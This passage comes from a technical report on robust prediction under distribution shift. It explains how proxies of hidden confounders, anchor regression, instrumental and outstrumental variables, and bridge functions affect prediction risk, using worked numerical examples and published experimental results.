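Regressing $Y$ on $C$, $P$ and $P_2$ directly would give a coefficient of 1.25.

Someone who knows that the direct effect is 1 can use the rule $c + p/2$, which estimates $U$ from the proxy alone. Its risk is 1.5 under any intervention on $C$, and $1.5 + m^2/4$ when the mean of $U$ rises by $m$. In every row of the table where $P$ keeps its equation, its risk is no higher than that of either rule without a proxy. However, its coefficient on $P$ is larger, so extra noise in $P$ adds $w/4$ to the risk instead of $w/9$.

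Suppose $P$ is instead a deprivation score for the household's postcode, taken from the last census. If it has the same joint distribution with the other variables in training, the pooled rule is the same. In a recession, however, the score doesn't change when the mean of $U$ rises by $m$, so the prediction falls short by $2m/3$. The risk is $4/3 + 4m^2/9$, which exceeds the risk without any proxy when $m > 0.93$. The score fits the earlier definition of a proxy, but hidden-confounder shift doesn't cover this change, because households with a given level of hardship now tend to have lower scores than before.

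### A hidden cause unrelated to the recorded one

In the example model $C$ already carries some information about $U$. Zuo and Wang analyse a case where the recorded cause carries none, so the proxy is the only source. The hidden cause is $C_1$, the recorded cause is $C_2$, the proxy is $X$, and

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

In training, $C_1$, $C_2$ and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

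On its own, $X$ is useless here because it rises with $C_1$ and falls with $C_2$, and these contributions cancel to give zero correlation with $Y$. Screening features by their individual correlation with the target would therefore discard it. Together with $C_2$, however, $X$ helps predict $Y$, because $X + C_2 = C_1 + \varepsilon_X$. The best estimate of $C_1$ is half of this sum, so the best rule for $Y$ is $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$. The effect of $C_2$ on $Y$ is 1 and is unconfounded, but its coefficient is 1.5 because the extra 0.5 corrects $X$ for the influence of $C_2$.

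Zuo and Wang derive the difference in risk between the pooled rule that uses $C_2$ alone and the pooled rule that uses both features. In environment $e$ it is

$$\Delta_e = 2\beta - \beta^2\,(s_{X,e}^2 - s_{2,e}^2) + \beta(2-\beta)(\mu_e - \mu_0)^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the coefficient on $X$, $s_{X,e}^2$ and $s_{2,e}^2$ are the variances of $X$ and $C_2$, $\mu_e$ is the mean of $C_1$, and $\mu_0$ is its mean in the pooled training data. A positive $\Delta_e$ means the proxy helps. The formula gives a prediction for each of three shifts.

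- A change in the mean of $C_1$ affects only the last term, which is never negative. The proxy becomes more valuable.
- Extra noise in $C_2$ raises both variances by the same amount, because $C_2$ is part of $X$. The value of the proxy stays the same.
- Extra noise in $X$ raises only the variance of $X$, so $\Delta_e$ falls and eventually becomes negative.

With unperturbed training data, $\beta = 1/2$. Without the proxy, the error is $C_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, which has variance 2. If the noise in $X$ has variance $q$, the error with the proxy is $\frac12 C_1 - \frac12\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$, which has variance $\frac14 + \frac{q}{4} + 1$. The proxy therefore increases the error variance when $q > 3$, which is three times the training value of $q$.

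| Environment | Risk with $C_2$ | Risk with $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by $\delta$ | $2+\delta^2$ | $1.5+\delta^2/4$ |
| $C_2$ gains noise of variance $\delta^2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $X$ gains noise of variance $\delta^2$ | 2 | $1.5+\delta^2/4$ |

The second prediction depends on $C_1$ and $C_2$ being independent. In the example model, where $U$ confounds $C$ and $Y$, extra noise of variance $w$ in $C$ adds $w/4$ to the risk without the proxy and $w/9$ with it.

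The threshold also depends on the training data. If the proxy's noise variance averages 3 across the training environments, $\beta$ is $1/4$ and the proxy hurts only once that variance exceeds 7, but the risk in an environment with a clean proxy rises from 1.5 to 1.625. A pooled predictor can therefore learn to give a proxy less weight only if the proxy was unreliable in some of the training environments.

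Unlabelled data from the new environment may not be enough to decide whether to keep the proxy. Zuo and Wang compare adding noise of variance $w$ to $C_1$ with adding the same noise to $X$. Both raise the variance of $X$ by $w$ and leave the distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ otherwise unchanged, so no method that selects features from unlabelled data can distinguish them. With $w = 4$, the rule that uses the proxy has a risk of 2.5 in either case, while the rule that omits it has a risk of 6 if the noise is in $C_1$ and 2 if it is in $X$. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should keep the proxy, because wrongly dropping it raises the risk by 3.5 and wrongly keeping it raises the risk by only 0.5.

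### Stable and unstable hidden variables

So far the proxy has carried information about one hidden cause. Mazaheri and colleagues study data in which every direct cause and direct effect of the target is hidden, and the recorded features, which they call proxies, are imperfect measurements of these hidden variables. In this report's terms, a measurement of a hidden effect is an anti-causal feature, because the target influences it indirectly.

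In their graphs, the environment can influence each hidden variable. What matters is where that influence enters.

Mazaheri and colleagues call a hidden variable $U$ good if it is a cause of the target (environment $\to U \to Y$). Its distribution may change across environments, but its relation to the target does not. Conditioning on $U$ would block the path from the environment to the target, and conditioning on an accurate measurement of $U$ nearly does. They call a hidden variable bad if it is an effect of the target that the environment also influences ($Y \to U \leftarrow$ environment). Such a variable is a collider, so conditioning on a measurement of it opens a path between the environment and the target.

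Their measure of instability is *context sensitivity*, which is how much information the environment still provides about the target once the features are known. It is zero for an invariant set. In the example model, if the mean of $U$ varies between environments with variance 1, context sensitivity is 0.076 bits with $C$ alone and 0.035 bits with $C$ and $P$. Neither set is invariant, but adding $P$ removes about half of the instability.

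To get exact results, Mazaheri and colleagues assume that each arrow transmits its information either perfectly or not at all. Suppose each measurement transmits with probability $1/2$. For a good hidden variable, context sensitivity is proportional to the chance that no measurement transmits, which is $1/2$ with one measurement, $1/4$ with two and $1/8$ with three. For a bad one, it is proportional to the chance that at least one measurement transmits, which rises from $1/2$ to $3/4$ to $7/8$. Without this assumption, they prove only upper bounds that move in the same directions.

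This supports using proxies under hidden-confounder shift, where the environment changes only the distribution of a hidden cause. But the framework assumes that the environment does not directly affect the measurements, so it does not cover extra noise in $X$, the change that made the proxy harmful in Zuo and Wang's analysis. Under that change, a proxy of a good hidden variable can still raise the error.

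### Causal information splitting

Many features measure a good and a bad hidden variable at once. Mazaheri and colleagues call them *ambiguous proxies*. Dropping one loses useful information, and keeping it brings in the instability. Causal information splitting tries to extract the good part by training a model on a different task:

1. Divide the training data by label, for example into people with high and low incomes.
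2. In each group, train a model to predict a good proxy from the ambiguous ones.
3. Apply both models to every case, since the labels of new cases are unknown.
4. Train the final predictor on the good proxy and the two sets of outputs.

This works because, among cases with the same label, the good proxy is independent of the bad hidden variable. Only the part of the ambiguous proxy that comes from the good variable helps predict the good proxy, so an ideal model does not use the rest.

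The method requires the two parts to be *separable*, meaning that one could in principle recover both from the ambiguous proxy. If the proxy consists of two numbers, $G + B$ and $G - B$, their average is the good part $G$. If it is the single number $G + B$, a linear model can only rescale it, and the bad part $B$ remains. Mazaheri and colleagues consider this their strongest assumption. They also assume *systemic sparsity*, which rules out direct arrows among hidden variables and among recorded features. Under these two assumptions, and with perfect-or-nothing transmission, they prove that adding the extracted feature to the good proxy never increases context sensitivity.

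Using proxies also requires knowing which ones are good. Mazaheri and colleagues propose starting from a few features that an expert can classify, then testing which other features depend on them among cases with the same label. A feature that depends on a good one is good or ambiguous, one that depends on a bad one is bad or ambiguous, and one that depends on both is ambiguous. The procedure needs an expert-classified feature for each bad hidden variable, which is hard to provide when nobody has observed those variables.

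In simulations where the ambiguous proxy was separable by design, splitting it was about as robust to shifts in the bad variable as using the good proxy alone. Splitting also kept some of the extra accuracy that the ambiguous proxy gave when the good variable shifted.

Mazaheri and colleagues then used US census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds \$50,000. They trained on 2019 data and tested on 2021 data in nine states, so the environments were before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Education was the good proxy. Commuting time was ambiguous because the pandemic increased working from home, and enrolment in Medicaid or a similar public health plan was ambiguous because a continuous-enrolment provision applied to Medicaid.

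| Features | Mean accuracy, 2019 | Mean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Education, commute and health plan | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Education and extracted features | 70.3% | 69.8% |
| Education only | 69.7% | 69.2% |

Splitting had the highest average accuracy in 2021, but the results varied by state. It was more accurate than using all the features directly in five of the nine states, and it outperformed both alternatives only in Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In California, Florida, New York and North Carolina, using the ambiguous features directly gave the highest accuracy despite the pandemic. Mazaheri and colleagues chose the three features to make the differences stark, and all nine states went through the same event, so the results are closer to a single test of the method than to nine separate tests.

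## Shifts of limited size and the predictors that guard against them

The argument that causal features are the safest choice assumes that interventions can be arbitrarily strong. Real shifts are often smaller. A recession, for example, raises hardship in an area by a limited amount, and a predictor built for much larger changes can have a higher error than necessary under the changes that occur.

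### Which variable shifts, and how far

Suppose $C$ is the only recorded feature in the example model. In a new environment the mean of $U$ is higher by $m$, and the equation for $C$ gains a constant $s$, so that $C = U + s + N_C$. The rule $\hat{y} = bc$ then has the risk

$$R(b) = (2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \big[(2-b)m + (1-b)s\big]^2.$$

The first three terms are the risk without any shift, which is lowest at $b = 1.5$. The bracket is the average error that the shifts cause.

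The risk of a rule with $b = 1$ does not depend on $s$, and the risk of a rule with $b = 2$ does not depend on $m$. When $s = 0$, the error of $2c$ is $Y - 2C = N_Y - N_C$. Because $U$ cancels out, the risk is 2 whatever the mean or variance of $U$. If nothing shifts, each of these rules has a risk 0.5 higher than that of $1.5c$.

If only one of the two shifts can occur, and only up to some limit, the best coefficient lies between 1.5 and the immune value. As the limit increases, the best coefficient moves closer to the immune value.

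If $m$ and $s$ can each take any value between $-K$ and $K$, ordinary regression's coefficient of 1.5 is worst-case optimal, however large $K$ is. In the worst case, $m = K$ and $s = -K$ (or the reverse), and the average error has size $K$ for every $b$ from 1 to 2. No coefficient can reduce this part of the error, so the best one minimises the rest, as ordinary regression does.

### Anchor regression

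Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use the differences between training environments to decide which shifts to guard against. An *anchor* is a recorded variable that no other variable in the model influences, such as the environment label. Let $r = Y - b^\top X$ be the error of a linear rule and $\bar{r}_e$ its average in environment $e$, with all variables centred on their overall training means. Anchor regression minimises

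$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar{r}_e)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{r}_e^{\,2}\big].$$

The first term is the error within environments and the second is the error between them. The analyst chooses $\gamma$.

- With $\gamma = 0$, only differences between cases in the same environment count.
- With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares on the pooled data.
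- As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the result approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which uses only differences between environments.

One can compute the predictor by multiplying each environment's averages by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, leaving the deviations from those averages unchanged, and running an ordinary regression on the altered data.

The guarantee covers linear models in which the anchor shifts the features, the target, the hidden variables or any combination of them. For every rule $b$, the objective equals the highest risk over all shifts $v$ that satisfy

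$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top,$$

where $A$ here stands for the anchor (not card spending) and the matrix $M$ contains its effects on the other variables. In words, the shifts must lie in directions in which the anchor moved the system during training, and they can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as the typical training shift. Shifts in hidden variables are allowed, whereas the optimality result for the causal predictor with a hidden confounder excluded them.

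### The coefficient moves away from the causal effect

Suppose the training environments of the example model differ only in the mean of $U$. These means have variance $t$ around an overall mean of 0, and $U$ has variance 1 within each environment. In an environment where the mean is $m$, the rule $bc$ has an average error of $(2-b)m$, so the objective is

$$(2-b)^2(1 + \gamma t) + (1-b)^2 + 1,$$

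and the minimum is at

$$b = \frac{3 + 2\gamma t}{2 + \gamma t}.$$

The objective also equals the risk of $bc$ in an environment with $m^2 = \gamma t$, so choosing $\gamma$ sets the largest shift to prepare for. The next table uses $t = 1$.

| Rule | $\gamma$ | Risk at $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (causal) | none | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| $1.5c$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
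| $\frac{5}{3}c$ (least squares) | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2 | 3.33 |
| $\frac{11}{6}c$ | 4 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| $2c$ | limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rule for $\gamma = 4$ beats $1.5c$ when $m^2$ exceeds 1, and it beats $2c$ when $m^2$ is below 10. The fully invariant rule, $2c$, beats $1.5c$ when $m^2$ exceeds 2.

The coefficient is 1.5 if there are no shifts between environments, and it rises towards 2 as $\gamma t$ grows. It approaches 2 because average $Y$ rises twice as much as average $C$ when the mean of $U$ rises, so a line through the environment averages has slope 2. That slope is right for predicting benefits in an area where hardship has risen. But the causal effect of changing a household's shortfall, $C$, is 1, so more protection makes the coefficient a worse estimate of that effect.

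Rothenhäusler and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a shift in the hidden confounder. Predicting with the direct causal effect gave a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every shift size they tried.

In practice nobody knows the largest future $m$. For normally distributed data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that anchor regression minimises a quantile of the error across values of the anchor, which suggests one way to pick $\gamma$. If the new environment's mean comes from the same normal distribution as the training means, $m^2$ is below $3.84t$ with probability 95%, and setting $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile of risk. But with nine training environments, as in the food-stamp task, the standard error of an estimate of $t$ is about half of $t$, so I wouldn't rely on the second digit of $\gamma$.

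### When the environment is a valid instrument

The environment label would reveal the causal effect if it were an instrument, like the payment lottery described earlier. The usual estimator is *two-stage least squares*. The first stage predicts $C$ from the instrument $Z$, and the second regresses $Y$ on those predictions. With a single feature and a single instrument, the result is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,C)} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,U)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,C)}$$

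in the example model, provided $Z$ is unrelated to $N_Y$. The last term is zero for a valid instrument, which must be independent of $U$. When the environments move $U$, the last term is 1 and the estimate is 2.

If the training environments instead shift the equation for $C$ by amounts with variance $t$ and do not shift $U$, the environment label is a valid instrument. The anchor coefficient becomes $(3+\gamma t)/(2+\gamma t)$, which falls from 1.5 towards the causal value of 1 as $\gamma t$ grows. The same method with the same $\gamma$ moves the coefficient in opposite directions, depending on which variable the environments shift.

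We can't tell from data on $C$ and $Y$ which case applies, because both models fit equally well. If the slope between environments is 2, the environments may have moved $U$, or they may have moved only $C$ in a model where its true effect is 2 and the errors $N_Y - N_C$ are confounded with it. The difference doesn't affect prediction, since $2c$ is immune to further shifts of the same kind in either model, but it matters a great deal for deciding what a cash payment would do to a household's benefit.

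Even with a valid instrument, the causal coefficient need not predict best. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which an anchor equal to $1$ or $-1$ shifts a feature $X$, a hidden $H$ confounds $X$ and $Y$, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

In the test environment, $X = 1.8 + H + \varepsilon_X$. The instrumental-variable method gives the correct effect, 1, as its coefficient and has a risk of 5. Least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.67 and a risk of 4.66. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 1.8^2$ gives 1.38 and a risk of 4.24, the lowest of any linear rule without an intercept.

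They also treat agreement between anchor regression and least squares as a sign that the relation is unconfounded. This requires an assumption that the agreement is not a coincidence. If the environments in the example model raise $U$ and the constant in the equation for $C$ by equal amounts, average $Y$ rises by 3 for every rise of 2 in average $C$. The slope between environments is then 1.5, the same as the slope within them, so anchor regression gives 1.5 for every $\gamma$ even though $U$ confounds the relation.

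Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, propose using the inputs from one domain as instruments for the inputs from another. In their graph, pictures of the same kind of object in two domains share the object's features, but each domain has its own confounder, such as lighting and background. The first stage predicts one domain's inputs from the other's, and the second predicts the labels from those predicted inputs. If the confounders in the two domains are related, for example because both sets of photographs come from the same country, one domain's inputs carry information about the other's confounder and are not valid instruments.

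Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in $P(Y \mid X)$ between domains to a change in the confounder, so they estimate the causal function. But in the example model that function is $c$, the worst rule in the table. Their argument is more plausible for animal photographs, where the content of the picture nearly determines the label and the confounder has little left to explain.

### When only noisy proxies of the anchor exist

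Anchor regression requires the training data to record the anchor, the variable whose distribution shifts. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* covers the case where the anchor is unobserved, and may be the hidden confounder itself, but the training data contain noisy measurements of it. The predictor doesn't use these measurements as inputs, so they can be missing at test time.

In the example model, $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in training. If the analyst could record $U$ and use it as the anchor, anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ would guard against every new distribution of $U$ whose mean square, $m^2 + v$, is at most 5. The coefficient would be $11/6$.

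We can use the number of vacant shops, $P = U + N_P$, in place of $U$. Half of the variance of $P$ is noise, so its *reliability* is $1/2$. The penalty for errors that vary with the anchor is then half as large as it should be, and the coefficient is $7/4$. This rule is optimal for mean squares up to 3 instead of 5. In general, with one anchor of variance 1, the limit on the mean square is $1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reliability.

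An analyst who knew $\rho$ could raise $\gamma$ to compensate. But in a numerical example in the paper, every reliability from 0.06 to 1 was compatible with the same data on the feature, the target and the proxy. Having several anchors adds another problem, because noise that differs across directions changes the shape of the protected set as well as its size.

A second proxy solves this if its noise is independent. Let $P_2$ be the length of the food bank queue from the earlier example. The corrected penalty replaces $\mathbb{E}[rP]^2/\mathbb{E}[P^2]$ with

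$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rP]\,\mathbb{E}[rP_2]}{\mathbb{E}[PP_2]}.$$

The noise raises $\mathbb{E}[P^2]$ to 2 but doesn't affect $\mathbb{E}[PP_2]$, which is 1, so the penalty is the same as with $U$ itself and the coefficient returns to $11/6$. If the anchor has several dimensions, each proxy must reflect all of them. One proxy for hardship and another for state policy would not guard against both at full strength.

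An analyst who expects a particular shift can do better with the paper's *targeted* version, which minimises the expected error for a specified mean and variance of the anchor. For $m = 2$ and $v = 1$ in the example model, it gives $1.5c + 1$, the best rule for that environment. The targeted version has a higher error if the shift doesn't happen.

The main experiment predicts hourly concentrations of fine particles in the air of five Chinese cities, mostly from weather data. For each city, the models trained on three seasons and predicted the fourth, which makes 20 test cases. Temperature served as the proxy. Cross-validation on the training seasons chose no extra protection in 11 cases, where the method is identical to least squares. The results for the other nine were:

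| Method | Mean squared error | Cases better than least squares | Largest increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares without temperature | 0.537 | | |
| Least squares with temperature | 0.536 | 5 of 9 | 0.026 |
| Anchor regression with temperature as proxy | 0.531 | 6 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Targeted version | 0.525 | 8 of 9 | 0.001 |

The gains are small, about 1% and 2%, but so is the downside. The targeted version also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season, so it is a form of domain adaptation. To test the correction for noise, the experimenters added artificial noise to temperature to make two copies with a reliability of 0.9. Unsurprisingly, using both copies gave the same average error as using one, 0.531, since there is little to correct at this reliability.

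### Shifts that the training environments never showed

Protecting a predictor against one kind of shift can make it more vulnerable to another. If the example model includes $P$ as a feature, the rule $1.5c + 0.5p$ has a risk of 1.5 for every distribution of $U$. The rule $2c$ is also unaffected by shifts in $U$, but its risk is higher. If a new state counts vacant shops differently and adds $d$ to every figure, however, the risk of $1.5c + 0.5p$ rises by $d^2/4$, compared with $d^2/9$ for the pooled rule $\frac{4}{3}c + \frac{1}{3}p$. Training environments that differ only in the mean of $U$ do not reveal this vulnerability.

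Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what the best possible guarantee is in such cases. Their model is

$$X = \text{shift} + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^\top X + \xi,$$

where hidden confounding can make $\eta$ and $\xi$ dependent. Only the shift differs between environments. It acts on the features, not on the target or the hidden confounder. The training data determine $\beta$ only in the directions in which the training environments moved the features.

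If the test shift stays within those directions, the worst-case risk is known and anchor regression can minimise it. Otherwise, many values of $\beta$ fit the training data equally well but imply different risks after the shift. Kostin and colleagues therefore minimise the highest risk over all these values and all allowed shifts. They must assume an upper limit on the size of $\beta$, because without one the highest risk can be infinite.

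The example model with a single training environment is a simple case. Suppose the analyst knows only that the effect of $C$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, and that a new environment may shift $C$ by up to $s$ in either direction without changing $U$. For $b \ge 0$, the highest risk of the rule $bc$ is

$$(2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + s^2(2+b)^2.$$

The last term comes from the possibility that the true effect is $-2$. The best coefficient is 1.5 for $s = 0$ and falls to 0.8 for $s^2 = 0.5$. From $s^2 = 1.5$ onwards it is 0, so the predictor ignores $C$. At $s^2 = 2$, the highest possible risk is 14 when ignoring $C$, compared with 26 for $1.5c$. The causal predictor $c$ would have a risk of 2, but the analyst cannot know that the effect is 1.

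The general theorem has the same form. For large enough shifts in new directions, the optimal predictor gives no weight to the features in those directions. Its worst-case risk still grows with the square of the shift, but more slowly than that of least squares or anchor regression, unless the relevant confounding is zero. For small shifts, the optimal predictor keeps part of the weight on those features.

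Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity measured in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which the experimenters had disabled one of the three predictor genes. The test data contained various proportions of cells with a different predictor gene disabled.

When the test data contained no unfamiliar kinds of intervention, anchor regression and a related method performed best. When they included any, both did worse than least squares, and the new method had the lowest error. Its advantage grew with the proportion of unfamiliar interventions. But disabling a predictor gene is close to the kind of shift the theory assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs when a hidden confounder shifts.

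### Learning the causal effect from changes in the outcome

Instruments work by changing the feature. Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, estimate a causal effect when the environment changes how the outcome arises, even if the distribution of the feature stays the same. The method has three steps:

1. In each environment, estimate the average of $Y$ for each value of $X$.
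2. Subtract the result for one reference environment from the others. Schur and colleagues call these differences the *contrast*.
3. Regress $Y$ on $X$ while adjusting for the contrast and the environment.

Suppose the effect of $X$ is 1 everywhere and a hidden variable $H$ averages $x^2$ among cases with $X = x$. In one environment $Y = X + H$ plus noise, and in another $Y = X + 3H$ plus noise, so the averages of $Y$ are $x + x^2$ and $x + 3x^2$. Subtracting the first average from the second removes the causal part and leaves $2x^2$, which is twice the average of $H$. This difference is the same for $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so cases with these values have the same average $H$. In the first environment their average outcomes are 0 and 2, so $Y$ rises by 2 when $X$ rises by 2, which gives the correct effect of 1.

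The method assumes that the causal effect is linear and the same in every environment, and that each value of $X$ can occur in every environment. The two most important further conditions are that the contrast determines the confounding in the reference environment, and that $X$ still varies among cases with the same contrast. An analyst can check the second condition but cannot verify the first from the data. Schur and colleagues prove that the method identifies the causal effect under these assumptions. They also give an upper bound on the bias when the contrast captures the confounding only imperfectly.

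With $C$ as its only predictor, the example model fails one condition or the other. If environments differ in the mean of $U$, the best rules are parallel lines, so the contrast is a constant and contains no information about how confounding varies with $C$. If they differ in the variance of $U$, the contrast is a multiple of $C$, so adjusting for it leaves no variation in $C$ to learn from.

In six simulated settings, the method had the lowest average error in estimating the effect at every sample size above 2,000, including three settings where the conditions were not guaranteed. The real-data test used the short-video platform Kuaishou. Its two environments were videos chosen by the usual recommendation algorithm and videos chosen at random. The task was to estimate how six video attributes, such as length and age, relate to watching time, and the reference was a regression on separate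 data from randomly chosen videos.

| Method | Average distance from the reference coefficients |
|---|---|
| Outstrumental variable regression | 0.019 |
| Linear model combined with a neural network | 0.095 |
| Least squares | 0.129 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.171 |

Anchor regression was further from the reference than least squares, as one might expect when the environment is not a valid instrument. The test favoured the new method, because half of its training data came from the same random policy as the reference. None of the methods used information about which half this was, but Schur and colleagues prove that the contrast captures the confounding in some special cases, including when one environment is nearly unconfounded. They measured the distance between coefficients, not prediction error in a new environment.

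## Using proxies to correct for a changed confounder distribution

An analyst can use a proxy to estimate how far the distribution of the hidden confounder has shifted, then recompute the prediction for the new environment, instead of guarding against every shift up to some size. This requires unlabelled data from the new environment, so it is domain adaptation.

The methods below assume *latent shift*, which extends hidden-confounder shift to include a proxy, now denoted $W$. Only $P(U)$ changes between environments, while $P(X, W, Y \mid U)$ stays fixed. This means $P(W \mid U)$ is also fixed, so the proxy is equally accurate in every environment.

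### A binary example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients have a chronic cough ($Y = 1$). Patients with low incomes ($U = 1$) are more likely to smoke and more likely to cough for other reasons, such as damp housing. The records don't include income, but they show whether a patient lives in a deprived district ($W = 1$). The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Low income | Higher income |
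|---|---|---|
| Lives in a deprived district | 90% | 20% |
| Smokes | 50% | 25% |
| Has a chronic cough, among smokers | 80% | 20% |

In the training hospital, 30% of patients have low incomes. Among smokers the share is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 0.46,$$

so the probability that a smoker has a chronic cough is $0.46 \times 0.8 + 0.54 \times 0.2 = 0.48$.

At a new hospital, 69% of patients live in deprived districts. If a share $q$ of them have low incomes, then $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.69$, which gives $q = 0.7$. Low-income patients then make up 82% of smokers, and the prediction for a smoker rises from 0.48 to 0.69. (That this equals the share in deprived districts is a coincidence.)

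If the proxy rates are $a$ for low-income patients and $b$ for the others, the solution is

$$q = \frac{P'(W=1) - b}{a - b},$$

where the prime marks the new environment. When $a = b$ there is no solution, because every income mix produces the same share in deprived districts. Rates that are nearly equal are almost as bad. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of $q$ is about 0.02 for rates of 90% and 20%, but about 0.3 for rates of 55% and 50%.

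The larger problem is that the whole table depends on $U$, which nobody recorded. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues discuss the easier case where $U$ is recorded during training, since an organisation may hold sensitive demographic data then but not when it uses the model. If the training hospital had asked its patients about income, the features could replace the proxy. At the new hospital, 42.5% of patients smoke, and solving $0.5q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.425$ again gives $q = 0.7$.

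An outside study of the proxy's accuracy would supply the first row of the table, but $P(W \mid U)$ is typically unknown in practice (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025, *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*). The methods differ mainly in how they deal with not knowing it.

### Recovering the hidden rates with a concept

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a second kind of auxiliary variable, a *concept*, through which the features affect the target. For example, a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread lies between the raw measurements and the diagnosis. In their graph, the features are independent of the target given $U$ and the concept, and the proxy is independent of all other variables given $U$.

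In the cough example, the concept could be the grade of airway inflammation on a scan. Suppose that 30% of training patients with one particular grade have low incomes, and that the rates for districts and smoking are the same as before. Suppose also that 80% of the low-income patients and 20% of the higher-income patients with this grade cough, whether or not they smoke. The hospital can observe the following shares.

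| Share of all patients with this grade | Total | Has a chronic cough |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.38 |
| Lives in a deprived district | 0.41 | 0.244 |
| Smokes | 0.325 | 0.155 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.115 |

Subtracting 0.8 times the first column from the second cancels the low-income patients out of every row, because 80% of them cough. The remainders, $-0.42$, $-0.084$, $-0.105$ and $-0.021$, come from higher-income patients alone. Dividing the second remainder by the first gives 0.2, the share of higher-income patients who live in deprived districts. Subtracting 0.2 times the first column instead cancels the higher-income patients, and the same division gives $0.162/0.18 = 0.9$, the share of low-income patients who live in deprived districts.

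The analyst can find the multipliers 0.8 and 0.2 without knowing anyone's income. Within one income group, smoking and district are independent, so the first remainder times the fourth must equal the second times the third. Only these two multipliers satisfy that equation. The analyst can't tell from it which group is poorer, but this doesn't matter because the prediction adds up both groups.

With more than two values of $U$, the same idea becomes an eigenvalue problem, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Kuroki and Pearl. The method fails if two groups have the same cough rate, or if smoking or district is unrelated to income. It also fails if smoking causes coughing by some route other than inflammation, so the concept must mediate the whole effect. The analyst must know how many values $U$ has, and for discrete data the features and the proxy must each have at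 least that many.

Once the analyst knows $P(W \mid U)$, the other training distributions that involve $U$ follow from linear equations. The new $P'(U)$ comes from the features, as in the calculation with smokers, and the prediction is

$$P'(y \mid x) \propto \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\, P(u \mid x)\, \frac{P'(u)}{P(u)}.$$

The method therefore needs data on the features, target, concept and proxy from one training environment, but only on the features from the new one. Adapting to another hospital means estimating new weights $P'(u)/P(u)$, without retraining.

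Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which $P(U=1)$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. With discretised features and a noisy proxy, adaptation reduced the typical error in the estimated probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. For continuous data, they replaced the eigenvalue calculation with a neural network whose structure follows the causal graph. They measured its ranking accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

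| Method | AUROC in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Neural network without the causal structure | 0.673 |
| No adaptation | 0.686 |
| Neural network with the causal structure | 0.813 |
| Correction with $U$ recorded in training | 0.917 |
| Trained on labelled data from the new environment | 0.919 |

The correction formula loses almost no performance when $U$ is observed, so most of the remaining gap comes from having to infer $U$. When the proxy was very noisy, the continuous version of the eigenvalue method did worse than no adaptation, possibly because the cancellation above relies on products of small differences.

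### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid estimating anything about $U$. Their multi-domain version needs no concept, but it does need labelled data from several environments. Suppose a second training hospital has the same rates as the first, and half of its patients have low incomes. Among smokers, the observable shares are:

| | Lives in a deprived district | Has a chronic cough |
|---|---|---|
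| First training hospital | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Second training hospital | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| New hospital | 77.6% | unknown |

Both columns are linear functions of the share of smokers with low incomes, so the hospitals lie on a straight line when one column is plotted against the other. The two training hospitals determine this line, and its value at 77.6% is 69.4%, the correct answer. This method doesn't require estimating income or the accuracy of the proxy.

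The line is an example of a *bridge function*, a function $h(w, x)$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid x] = \sum_w h(w, x)\, P^e(w \mid x)$$

in every environment. For smokers, $h$ is 0.886 when $w = 1$ and 0.029 when $w = 0$, which are the heights of the line at 100% and 0%. These are not the cough rates of any actual group. They are the values that average to 0.8 among low-income smokers and 0.2 among the others, and because they do so for each value of $U$, the same $h$ works for any income mix.

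The concept version uses a single training environment. Within one grade of inflammation, smoking has no effect on coughing, but smokers are more likely to have low incomes. Comparing smokers with non-smokers can therefore replace comparing the two hospitals. Tsai and colleagues learn $h$ as a function of the proxy and the concept, then average it over their joint distribution given $x$ in the new environment.

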